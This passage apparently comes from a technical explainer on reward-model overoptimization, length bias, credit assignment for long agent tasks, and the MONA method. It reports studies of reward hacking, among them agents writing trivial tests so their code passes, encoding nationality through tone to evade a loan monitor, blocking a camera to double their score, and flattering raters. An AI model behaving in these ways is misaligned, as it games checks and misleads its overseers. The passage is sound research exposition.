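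They compared PPO with *best-of-n sampling*, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy's weights. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold scores follow

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here α describes the early improvement and β the later damage. (This β has nothing to do with the weight of the KL penalty.) The constants differ between the two methods. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak, which for reinforcement learning is at d = e^{α/β − 1}, with a gold score of β times that distance. Take α = 1 and β = 0.4 as an invented example:

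| KL divergence | 1 | 4 | 20 | 64 | 148 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold score | 1.00 | 1.45 | 1.79 | 1.35 | 0 |

At a divergence of 148, all the improvement is gone. In general, this happens at about 7.4 times the divergence of the peak under the reinforcement learning formula, and at 4 times under the best-of-n formula. The peak is very sensitive to β. Lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a divergence of 20 to about 106 and raises the best score from 1.79 to 3.09.

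Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models lower β, while α for reinforcement learning stays about the same. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 learned almost nothing. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in quality. Suppose a proxy's score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of true quality, then on average 80 per cent of any increase in the proxy score is real improvement. The other 20 per cent is noise, so quality rises less than the score does, but it still rises. For quality to fall, the proxy must be systematically wrong about responses unlike those in its training data. The researchers give the example of a reward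 model that learns from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keeps rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

These curves leave out failures caused by flawed human judgments, such as a labeller's preference for copied sentences, because the experiment treats the gold model as correct by definition. The GPT-3 models in the study also could not deliberately manipulate the reward model, and the researchers warned that the curves may not hold for models that can.

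Later work has extended the result beyond PPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and similar methods and finds that the formula predicts GPT-4's preferences with half the error of a quadratic curve. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) summarises two results about policy size that seem to disagree. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters overoptimized about equally. With DPO-like methods, a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimized less than a 1-billion-parameter one. The likely reason is that in DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

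### Longer answers

Length bias is mostly a language-model problem, because a language model controls how long its responses are, while the Atari experiments used clips of equal length and hid the ends of episodes from the agent.

Stiennon and colleagues had people improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited version higher. It did for 82.8 per cent of the edits, and a second group of people preferred the edited version almost as often, for 84.1 per cent. When the edits also shortened the summary, the reward model's rate fell to 62.6 per cent, while people's fell only to 76.4. Because people and the reward model judged the same edits, this is good evidence of a real error in the reward model. Length also explained about a third of the 6.7-billion-parameter model's advantage over its supervised counterpart.

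Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found a larger effect. In three settings, most of the increase in reward during training came from longer responses. A reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement over supervised models. They traced the problem mainly to reward models, which pick up the bias from preference data. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) likewise reports a strong correlation, across 4,000 responses, between length and the score from a reward model trained on the Helpful and Harmless dialogues.

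A preference for length can be reasonable, though. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often want more detail, which makes responses longer. If so, a correction that removes every correlation with length would also remove some of what people value. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that annotators may link length with quality without noticing. It adds a term to the reward model's training that weakens such accidental links, and reports better results than with a simple length penalty.

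Length bias has proved hard to remove. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests a further correction on recent reward models whose training was already meant to remove it. Across four measurements, the rank correlation between reward and length was 0.27 to 0.47 before the correction. The correction didn't significantly lower any of them, and it raised one from 0.37 to 0.44. For DPO-like methods, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* finds that penalizing length changes the trade-off between KL divergence and quality but doesn't stop overoptimization, and may worsen it. Length bias is the easiest reward model error to measure, and a policy that can't exploit it may exploit a different error.

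### How fresh does the feedback have to be?

Christiano and colleagues concluded in 2017 that human feedback has to be intertwined with training. Three years later, Stiennon and colleagues collected it in large batches, called this the "offline setting", and got better summaries than anyone before them. These results are compatible because the two papers describe different procedures. In the failed Pong runs, every comparison was of an untrained agent's behavior. In the summarization project, the researchers repeatedly trained new policies, sent samples from them to labellers, and retrained the reward model on everything collected so far, so they were still gathering feedback on new policies, but in larger batches.

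Atari agents didn't need constant feedback either. When Ibarz and colleagues used human labellers, new labels arrived about every six hours, or roughly 40 times in a run of 50 million steps. Training failed when the reward model stayed fixed throughout.

Ziegler and colleagues trained language models on human choices between samples from the original model, and compared them with models trained on choices collected during training (online). For happy or descriptive continuations, the two methods worked equally well with 5,000 choices each, and labellers split about 50–50 between the results. For summaries, with 60,000 choices each, labellers preferred the online version in 64 per cent of cases on Reddit posts and 65 per cent on news. That gap may be partly luck, since each figure compares single training runs. In the same set of tests, labellers preferred a Reddit model trained on 30,000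 choices to the one trained on 60,000 in 60 per cent of cases.

Online collection also meant that some of a careless labeller's answers had already been used to train the reward model by the time quality checks identified the labeller. The researchers therefore recommended collecting labels in batches in future work.

Of the possible reasons why language models can go longer between updates, pretraining is probably the most important. A policy that already writes sensible text doesn't have to change much, and a reward model built from the same network starts with useful representations of text. An Atari agent and its reward model both start from random weights, and the agent's first clips show almost none of the behavior it eventually learns. The style tasks support this explanation because they succeeded with 5,000 human choices, even though their reward models were trained without any samples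 from the final policy.

The KL penalty also keeps the policy close to its starting point, but Gao and colleagues found that stopping early has the same effect on the gold score, so the penalty itself isn't essential. Larger reward models tolerate more optimization, although the 1.3-billion-parameter model used by Stiennon and colleagues still failed when they optimized against it too much.

Better labels should discourage copying, but they don't give a reward model information about responses that nobody has labelled. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers closely, and on a set of paired summaries the labellers agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73 per cent). Copying also depended on the starting point. When Ziegler and colleagues began from a supervised summarizer instead of the raw language model, copying of whole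 sentences fell from 71 to 6 per cent on Reddit and from 98 to 30 per cent on news, with the same labellers. In their 2020 project, Stiennon and colleagues changed the labels, the model size and the starting point all at once, so their success doesn't show how much each change contributed.

The overoptimization formula gives a rough estimate of what fresh feedback is worth. If training covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by

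$$\beta\, d \log k.$$

In the invented example, at the distance where a single stage would peak, going from one stage to two adds about 1.24 points. Going from two to four adds the same amount, so each extra stage adds less than the one before. Gao and colleagues derived this by assuming that α and β stay the same from stage to stage, and they didn't test it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, likewise describes repeated retraining as slowing overoptimization with diminishing gains.

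### Reusing old labels

In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) try to avoid the cost of collecting new comparisons. A reward model of limited size can't be accurate on every response. Ordinary training makes it accurate on responses from the supervised model, but the policy soon generates different ones. They prove that this mismatch can lead to the wrong policy even with unlimited data.

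Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. The weight is

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y^+ \mid x)\, \pi_{\text{now}}(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y^+ \mid x)\, \pi_{\text{start}}(y^- \mid x)},$$

where y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and rejected responses. If the first has become three times as likely and the second twice as likely, the pair counts six times. This is importance sampling again, now applied to the reward model's training data instead of the policy's.

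With a gold reward model as the judge, the method raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter summarizer from 62.9 to 73.6 per cent, averaged over three runs. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model it went from 64.9 to 79.8. But the method also changes the KL penalty, which now measures distance from the policy at the last retraining instead of from the original model. A separate set of single runs shows how much this matters:

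| Method | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6 |
| PPO, with the critic reset | 60.0 |
| PPO, with the penalty's reference moved | 67.5 |
| Full method, reward model retrained once | 68.6 |
| Full method, reward model retrained twice | 71.7 |

About two-thirds of the gain came without any change to the reward model. The weighting was also very mild. Raw ratios vary so much that Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001, so a pair that has become 10⁴⁰ times less likely keeps about 91 per cent of its weight. The idea may be right, but the language experiments are weak evidence for reweighting. Reweighting old pairs also cannot show what people would think of a kind of response that isn't among them.

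### What a KL penalty can't do

Gao and colleagues varied the weight of the KL penalty and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made the policy stop sooner, but at any given distance the responses were no better. They caution that this may depend on their settings.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) also supports this. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained on grades from a 14-billion-parameter language model, which graded responses without reasoning first. A much larger model then acted as the gold judge. The policy exploited the smaller judge to a similar degree with no penalty and at all four penalty weights, from 0.001 to 0.1.

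*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage a bad reward can do but doesn't fix the reward. It also notes that some recent large training runs omit the penalty, including one that used PPO with rule-based rewards for reasoning. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) restrains the policy by penalizing large gradients instead, which worked clearly better than a KL penalty when the reward model was weak.

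Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the penalty can fail completely. The name refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The result depends on how often the reward model makes enormous errors. Suppose it overrates some responses by at least x points, and the reference model writes such a response with probability 1/x². A policy could write them slightly more often, with probability 10/x, and otherwise behave exactly as before. Its average reward then rises by about 10. For a rare event like this, the KL divergence is approximately

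$$\frac{10}{x} \log\left(\frac{10/x}{1/x^2}\right) = \frac{10}{x} \log(10x).$$

With x at one million, the policy writes an overrated response once in 100,000 attempts, and the divergence is only 0.00016. The penalty is therefore tiny, and almost every response is as good or bad as it was before training. Distributions like this one, in which extreme values aren't very rare, are called *heavy-tailed*. If the probability of an error above x were e^−x instead, the distribution would be *light-tailed*, and the same change to the policy would produce a divergence of about 10.

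For language models, the proof relies on the deterministic transitions and final score that make the task a bandit. These properties let a policy raise the probability of one exact response. In a game with random events, an agent can't always produce the outcome that the reward model overrates.

Current reward models probably don't have such heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of sampled texts with two open reward models. The scores looked light-tailed for ordinary chatbot responses, though one test on random strings of tokens was ambiguous. The researchers also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best one in 1 per cent of its responses would have a divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. Capping the reward would also rule out the catastrophe.

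A second theorem shows that if errors are both light-tailed and independent of quality, responses keep improving as the penalty weakens. Yet in the experiments with human and gold judges, quality eventually fell. Reward models' errors are therefore probably not independent of quality, as Kwa and colleagues also suspect.

### Which failures would another algorithm avoid?

An optimizer can't fix an objective whose highest-scoring behaviour is bad, and the evidence for this covers very different algorithms. In Atari, agents exploited outdated reward models under both policy gradients and Q-learning. In language, quality rose and then fell under PPO, best-of-n sampling and DPO. Gao and colleagues found that PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to lower quality by the same amount, but their results were much more similar when plotted against the proxy score.

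| Failure | Main cause | Would it persist under another optimizer? |
|---|---|---|
| Endless Pong rallies; loopholes in frozen Atari reward models | Reward model | Yes, until new comparisons correct it |
| Dropping the ball to get an easy hit | Labellers | Yes |
| Summaries that copy whole sentences | Labellers, helped by the choice of starting model | Yes, if it starts from the same model |
| Overlong responses | Labellers and reward model | Yes |
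| Quality that falls as the score rises | Reward model | Yes, at a different speed |
| Gibberish without a KL penalty | A reward that doesn't measure sense | Yes, if it searches far enough |
| One fixed response per prompt | The bandit objective without a KL penalty | Yes, even with a perfect reward |
| Fluent text that is as bad as possible | A sign error in the code | Yes |
| Responses that shrink because of a badly trained critic | PPO | No, if the method has no critic |

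Only the failure in the last row is specific to PPO. The bandit form directly causes the failure in just one row, and it prevents some of the Atari failures because it has no badly timed rewards to collect and no restarts to exploit. It also makes best-of-n sampling easy, because a program can generate many complete responses to one prompt and compare them before anything irreversible happens.

A "Yes" in the table assumes that the optimizer gets far enough to reach the bad behaviour. A weak optimizer may stop while true quality is still rising, and early stopping does this deliberately. It is hard to know when to stop, because the reward model's score keeps rising after true quality peaks. Finding the peak requires a judge that the policy hasn't been trained against.

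## What returns when training covers conversations and long tasks?

A single response is a bandit problem because only the model's own writing comes between the prompt and the score. This is still true when training on long reasoning, although the model writes much more. In conversations and agent tasks, users, websites and programs also respond before the score, and their responses depend on what the model did. Training on these tasks therefore brings back the long horizon of the Atari experiments and the incentive to do something now because it will increase the reward later.

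### Which bandit conditions break?

According to *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a model uses 200 to 800 tokens on a grade-school maths problem and 10,000 to 30,000 or more on a competition problem. The objective is still a bandit objective, but credit assignment gets harder because the model gets only one reward, for the final answer, across thousands of tokens. A program can still return to any point in a response by feeding the text up to that point back into the model, as VinePPO does. *From Reasoning to Agentic* notes that this doesn't restore the model's exact internal state, so it can add some noise to the estimates.

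An agent works in turns. In each turn, the model writes a response that may contain a command, such as a search or some code to run, and the environment sends something back. Call everything so far h, the model's response a and the reply from outside o. The probability of an episode is then

$$P(\text{episode}) = D(x) \prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\, P(o_t \mid h_t, a_t).$$

For plain text, the last factor is always 1. For an agent it usually isn't, because a request can time out, a web page can change, and a user can reply in many ways, so the model can no longer choose a whole episode in advance. These factors still drop out of the policy gradient, so REINFORCE and GRPO work as before, as long as they train only on the tokens the model wrote.

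| Setting | Turns | Tokens per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 1 | 200–800 |
| Competition maths | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more |
| Household tasks in a text simulator (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| Web navigation (WebArena) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| Software engineering (SWE-bench) | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |
| Operating a desktop computer (OSWorld) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

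These are the survey's typical ranges. It also cites one software-engineering setup that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, or roughly 2,000 tokens per turn.

Much of the environment is also hidden. An agent sees the results of a database query but not the database, and it sees a file's contents only when it opens the file. The text so far is therefore not a complete state, which can make it impossible to work out credit from records alone. The survey proves this with a small example, retold here with two search tools. Suppose a hidden switch is on half the time. The agent uses tool A when the switch is on and tool B when it is off, and it always succeeds, but the records leave out the switch. Perhaps A always works and B works only when the switch is off, in which case A is better. Or perhaps B always works and A works only when the switch is on, in which case B is better. The records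 are identical in both cases, so collecting more of them would not reveal which tool deserves more credit. Someone would have to restore the same situation and try the other tool. For an agent, that can mean restarting a container or a browser, which takes seconds to minutes each time.

### One score for 64 turns

Suppose eight attempts to fix a software bug produce two successes, with a reward of 1, and six failures, with a reward of 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so GRPO gives every token in a successful attempt an advantage of 1.73 and every token in a failed one −0.58. If one of the failed attempts took 64 turns and a single bad edit caused the failure, the other 63 turns get the same penalty as the edit, even if they include finding the right file and reading the error message correctly.

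These mistakes cancel out for a step that every attempt contains. If all eight attempts open the right file, the pushes add up to 2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58, which is zero apart from rounding. The credit for rarer steps depends more on luck. If three of the eight attempts, picked at random, include a harmless check, there is a 36 per cent chance that all three failed, and training then discourages the check. More attempts would correct this, but each one can take more than 100,000 tokens.

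There is no general multiplier for how much noisier the return becomes as an episode gets longer. The survey explains this in one place, but in another it gives a 100-turn episode as 100 times noisier, which is wrong as a general rule. In the coin-flip example from the first section, longer episodes were noisier because every step added its own random reward. If an agent receives only a single pass-or-fail result, the standard deviation of its return is at most 0.5, however many turns it takes.

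The effect of each turn usually shrinks as episodes get longer. A turn that raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points is about as easy to detect in a long episode as in a short one. But if 100 turns contribute equally to that 10-point gain, each adds only 0.1 points, and detecting the effect of one turn takes about 10,000 times as many attempts. Real tasks seem to lie in between, with many routine turns and a few decisive ones. The survey describes a failure called the *echo trap*, in which agents trained on one score per episode settle into repeating the same safe actions.

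One remedy is to treat each turn as a single action. In the software example, this cuts the number of decisions from tens of thousands, one for each token the model writes, to 64. Turn-PPO takes this approach and estimates an advantage for each turn. ArCHer, an earlier method from 2024, trains at the level of both turns and tokens. A critic learns which turns were valuable, and its estimates then serve as rewards for training the model's choice of tokens within each turn.

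### Comparing steps that start from the same place

Training can sometimes do without a critic, because several attempts at one task often pass through the same situation. GiGPO, a 2025 extension of GRPO, groups the steps at which different attempts saw the same observation and compares how well the attempts did from that point on. This comparison gives each step a *step advantage*, which GiGPO adds to the usual episode advantage in a fixed proportion. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces GACA, which varies the proportion from step to step.

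GACA relies more on the step advantage when the model's response was surprising. It measures surprise as the average of minus the log-probability of the response's tokens, divided by the average for the whole attempt. If the result is c, the weight on the step advantage is

$$\lambda = \min(0.5 + 0.25c,\; 1),$$

and the episode advantage gets the remaining 1 − λ.

In an invented shopping task, eight attempts see the same page of search results. Six open the right product. Four of those buy it in the right size and succeed, while the other two choose the wrong size and fail. The last two attempts open the wrong product and buy it. Half of all attempts succeed, so each failure has an episode advantage of −0.5 (the method doesn't divide by the spread for WebShop, and the example ignores discounting). On the right product's page, four of six attempts succeed, so choosing the wrong size has a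 step advantage of about −0.67. On the wrong product's page, no attempt succeeds, so buying it has a step advantage of 0.

| Step in a failed attempt | Surprise, c | Episode advantage | Step advantage | GACA's mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the right product | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Then buys the wrong size | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.67 | −0.65 |
| Opens the wrong product | 1.2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
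| Then buys it | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.15 |

The method penalizes choosing the wrong size most, and steps taken after the attempt was already lost only a little. But it still penalizes opening the right product in that attempt, because it compares steps by how each attempt ended, which also depends on later mistakes. Only the other attempts that opened the right product correct this, by raising the step's average advantage to (4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5)/6, or about +0.17, compared with −0.5 for opening the wrong product.

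The paper trains Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and reports these success rates:

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B (%) | ALFWorld, 7B (%) | WebShop, 1.5B (%) | WebShop, 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 90.8 | 67.4 | 75.2 |
| HGPO, which also compares histories | 94.9 | 96.0 | 78.1 | 79.3 |
| GACA | 96.9 | 98.2 | 81.0 | 83.6 |

Only the last row comes from the paper's own training runs. The other rows are figures from earlier papers, which used different training and, for HGPO on WebShop, a limit of 30 steps instead of 15. The paper's own tests of the smaller model on ALFWorld are more informative. Using only the episode advantage gave 85.9 per cent, 13 points above the published GRPO result, so more than half of GACA's lead over GRPO there comes from something other than better credit assignment. Using only the step advantage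 gave 84.6, and the best fixed mixture gave 93.1. Randomly shuffling the surprise scores within each attempt lowered GACA from 96.9 to 88.5.

The evidence that mixing helps is therefore fairly good, but the benefit of adapting the mixture is less certain. The adaptive mixture beats the best fixed one by 3.8 points, or about five of the 128 test tasks, and the main result comes from one trained model. The researchers also selected that model's best checkpoint by its success on the evaluation tasks. But the method takes little extra time, adding 0.09 seconds to an update of about 372 seconds, because it reuses probabilities that training has already computed.

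### Asking the model which turns mattered

On long searches, an agent rarely sees exactly the same page in two attempts, and the history may not fit in the model's context. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin et al., 2026) uses the summaries that agents write when their context fills up. The model has to cite the earlier turns that contained important evidence. Because a model could cite everything, the method compares its citations across attempts. It counts two searches as the same action if they retrieve largely the same documents.

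In a successful attempt, a cited turn gets extra credit, and even more if at least two successful attempts and no failed ones cite a matching turn. If failed attempts cite it too, the extra credit disappears. In a failed attempt, a cited turn gets extra blame if at least two failed attempts and no successful ones cite it. All other turns keep the ordinary GRPO advantage.

For example, suppose a successful attempt has an advantage of 1 and a failed one −1, and the multipliers, which are invented here, are 1.2 for an ordinary citation and 1.5 for a repeated one. In one of the paper's illustrations, the question is when "Catherine, of the birthplace of Franco Silva" died. If two successful attempts cite a search for Silva's birthplace and no failed one does, that turn gets +1.5. A search for "Silva obituary" that only failed attempts cite, at least twice, gets −1.5. A search that both kinds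 of attempt cite gets +1 in the successes and −1 in the failures. Self-Credit therefore sharpens the contrast between turns, but a useful step in a failed attempt can still wrongly get the full ordinary penalty.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on BrowseComp-Plus, where an agent answers questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. The method beat the untrained agents by 37.0 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and 36.2 with a 32-billion-parameter one. These gains combine the effects of training and summaries. It beat the strongest trained baseline by 8.5 and 5.6 points, or about seven and five of the test's 83 questions. The trained baselines included GRPO, GiGPO and two methods for managing long contexts. The method also led by 4.9 points on GAIA and 4.7 on xBench-DeepSearch, two sets of research questions that require searching the web.

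Other methods use a language model to estimate, after an attempt ends, what would have happened without a certain turn. If an attempt succeeded and the model estimates the chance of success without turn 12 at 0.3, turn 12 gets a credit of 0.7. This is easy to compute without running the environment again, but the 0.3 is a guess. *From Reasoning to Agentic* recommends checking such estimates by restoring the environment and trying a different action.

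### How good is the evidence for finer credit?

The survey covers 69 papers up to July 2026 and examines 42 of them in detail. Thirty-nine of the 42 test what their credit method contributes by removing or changing it. But only 19 compare methods with fully matching models, data and budgets, only 10 repeat the training, and 21 report no measure of uncertainty. The 42 papers aren't a random sample, so these shares may not hold for the whole field. The papers also use different benchmarks, which makes it impossible to rank the methods.

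Credit methods have also been tested mostly on shorter episodes, of 5 to 30 turns, while software agents often take 50 to 100 or more. No paper in the survey gives a systematic answer to whether a fixed amount of computing should go to better credit assignment or to more attempts. The survey's guess is that better credit assignment becomes the better choice as episodes get longer. That seems plausible, because extra attempts also need more computing as episodes grow.

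*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, finds that training and evaluation have both moved from a single final score to step-by-step signals. It warns that both can rely on the same mistaken idea of progress. If an agent earns credit for steps that look useful to a judge, and a similar judge then evaluates it, a high score may show only that the agent has learned what such judges score highly.

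### How is this different from Atari?

The two horizons are similar when measured in decisions. The Atari agents looked about 100 steps ahead, and the software agents averaged 64 turns. The Atari problem was easier in one way, because the reward model scored every step and A2C could learn from rewards a few frames away. An agent that gets only a pass or fail at the end has no intermediate rewards to learn from.

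Three other differences favour language models. The first is a strong starting policy. If a model solves a task 30 per cent of the time, the chance that eight attempts all fail is about 6 per cent, so the model nearly always has a success to learn from. At a success rate of 1 per cent, the chance that all eight fail is 92 per cent, and a policy with random weights would practically never fix a bug or book a flight. Because this kind of training needs occasional successes, the starting model also limits what it can achieve.

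Training also samples many attempts at the same task, which removes differences in difficulty and lets methods like GiGPO compare steps. Simulators could have allowed this for Atari too, but the 2017 algorithm learned from a stream of ordinary play. Finally, a program can check many results, for instance by running a test suite. The researchers in 2017 used human comparisons because they wanted to teach goals that no program could score. Personal assistants and open-ended research still have this problem, and according to the survey, credit assignment with uncertain or subjective rewards is largely unsolved.

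### Training on whole conversations

Conversations usually have no test suite, and ordinary RLHF trains each reply as if nothing followed it. As in the booking example, this can favour guessing the day over asking for it. One fix is to have people compare whole conversations, so that a question gets credit for the better booking it leads to. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) cites multi-turn preference training by Lior Shani and colleagues as an example of the move towards longer horizons.

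Judging a reply by the whole conversation is much noisier than judging the reply itself. Suppose asking for the day raises the chance that a conversation ends well from 50 to 60 per cent. A labeller compares one conversation that began with the question and one that didn't, prefers whichever ended better, and picks at random if they ended equally well. The labeller will prefer the conversation with the question 55 per cent of the time. A result of 55 per cent is two standard errors above 50 per cent only after about 400 such comparisons. A labeller who sees only the two replies, and understands why the question helps, might choose correctly almost every time.

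Training can take later turns into account in two ways. It can wait for the outcome and trace credit back to each reply, or it can use a labeller's prediction of whether a reply will help. Waiting for the outcome can uncover useful replies that no labeller would have recognised, but it is noisy and needs a real or simulated user to continue the conversation. Using predictions depends on how well the labeller can foresee a reply's effects.

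Some methods evaluate individual turns in a conversation. SWEET-RL, which the credit-assignment survey describes, trains a critic that has access to the correct answer and the rest of the conversation. It then uses the critic's turn-by-turn judgements to train a policy that has access to neither. ITPO derives rewards for individual turns from changes in the model's own probabilities, and its tests include tutoring and recommendations.

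### Does scoring one reply remove the incentive to steer?

Learning from later turns can also reward manipulation. Suppose an assistant can make a user dependent on it early in a conversation, which leads to higher ratings later. Training that adds up the ratings over the conversation reinforces the early manipulation. If training instead scores each reply separately and takes the prompts from a fixed collection, later ratings don't affect the early reply's reward, so the objective doesn't directly reward steering the user.

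That is a claim about the training signal, from which we can only partly predict how the model will behave. A model trained to predict one token at a time can still write coherent paragraphs, and, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, a model with short-sighted training can still act over long periods. Pretraining data contain examples of people planning, persuading and manipulating, and a model may generalise from them. If a long-term aim never lowers the score of any single reply, training on single replies creates no pressure to remove it.

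When labellers judge a reply by where they expect it to lead, their expectations about later turns also affect the reward. This helped in the booking example, but it also rewards a reply that merely convinces the labeller that things will go well. A short-sighted policy can also learn a long-term strategy if the strategy's first step happens to score well for other reasons.

Training on single replies therefore removes only one source of long-term steering, reinforcement by later rewards, and leaves others in place.

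### Keeping agents short-sighted on purpose

Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, turn this limited protection into a training method for agents. *Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval* (MONA) trains each step on its own reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later:

$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s, a) = r_{\text{immediate}}(s, a) + r_{\text{approval}}(s, a).$$

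MONA doesn't pass any later reward back to earlier steps, which amounts to setting γ = 0. The agent can still learn plans of many steps, but only if the overseer sees why each step is a good idea. This is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, where an agent gets a high reward in an undesired way by combining steps that wouldn't achieve it separately. The researchers prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it still has an incentive to influence its current approval, for example by misleading the overseer.

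MONA was tested in three settings. In the first, a language model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code that has to pass them. A second model scores the tests for correctness but ignores whether they cover the whole problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the coding step easy. Its measured reward was higher than the MONA-trained model's, but its code did worse on separate, high-quality tests. This result held over ten training runs per method, although the setup was unusual because the prompt told the model it was a bad programmer so that it would have room to improve.

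In the second setting, the agent summarises a loan application, then decides on the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalises any mention of the applicant's nationality. The data is constructed so that nationality predicts the correct decision every time and cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. The agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning avoided the penalty but conveyed nationality through the tone of its summaries. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it described a Welsh woman's debts favourably and an English woman's with concern. Changing only the nationality greatly reduced this agent's score, which shows that its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA agent scored close to the best possible for an agent that ignores nationality, and changing the nationality made little difference to its score.

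The monitor apparently didn't cause the agent to hide its reasoning. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. It still hid its reasoning, perhaps because earlier safety training had made it reluctant to mention nationality openly.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. Each box pushed in earns 1 point, each step subtracts 0.01, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can score twice. Suppose the intended solution takes 5 steps and the hack takes 15. The totals are then 0.95 and 1.85, so an agent trained to maximize its total reward should learn the hack. Under MONA, moving a box in front of the camera loses 0.01 and earns no approval, and the second point is never credited to that move.

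*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) takes the final rates for PPO from the MONA team's released data. Ordinary training led to the hack in 91.5 per cent of episodes and the intended behaviour in 7.7 per cent. With MONA, the figures were 0 and 99.9 per cent. The MONA team also started the grid agent from a policy that already used the hack, and MONA trained the hack away. This helps with the worry about habits from pretraining, but only for a habit that lowers the agent's reward or approval during training.

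### What short-sightedness costs

MONA gives up strategies that work for reasons the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues' example is AlphaGo's "Move 37" against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An agent that needed those experts' approval for each move would probably never learn it. MONA can still do better than imitating an expert. If the approval equals the expert's expected future reward after each possible action, choosing the action with the highest approval at every step gives a policy at least as good as the expert's. But MONA will usually earn less measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning.

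The size of this performance loss depends on the overseer's foresight. When the researchers added noise to the approval in Camera Dropbox, a fully short-sighted agent solved the task less reliably. Letting the agent look a few steps further ahead restored good performance without the hack, but the hack returned when it looked too far ahead. The researchers could find the safe range in this small grid because they already knew what the hack looked like.

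The approval also has to come from a prediction rather than an observed outcome. In the loan task, the researchers tried approving each summary according to the decision that a separate, frozen model made after reading it. The agent again learned to signal nationality through its tone, and the frozen model picked up the signal. This raises a concern about the turn-level methods described earlier, which improve credit assignment by tracing real outcomes back to individual steps, the information that MONA withholds. A better turn-level method would help an agent learn undesired long-term strategies as well as good ones.

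Researchers disagree about what to show the people who give feedback. Kaiqu Liang and colleagues proposed in 2025 to show raters the simulated consequences of a response, so that they wouldn't reward an answer that only sounds good. Farquhar and colleagues accept that this can reduce flattery, which can happen in a single reply, but argue that it invites multi-step hacking. They would keep basing feedback on foresight and use other methods against flattery. Their loan experiment supports the warning. Which danger matters more probably depends on whether the agent can set up a misleading outcome, which is easier over a long task than in one reply.

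The MONA team didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still notice and correct most reward hacking. The team saw it as preparation for agents whose strategies people can't understand.

A later test shows how much MONA depends on accurate approval. Heath replaced the exact approval in Camera Dropbox with two trained classifiers, one predicting the intended behaviour and the other predicting the hack. The reward was the difference between their outputs. The best version never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that fails at almost everything will also fail to hack. The agent trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. Training the second classifier also requires knowing what the hack looks like, and MONA's main attraction is that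 the overseer doesn't need to know this.

### Manipulation that needs only one reply

MONA offers no protection when a single action can earn an undeserved reward. In the programming task, for example, the agent could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Flattery can also earn reward in a single action, and the incentive to flatter is stronger when the reward comes from users.

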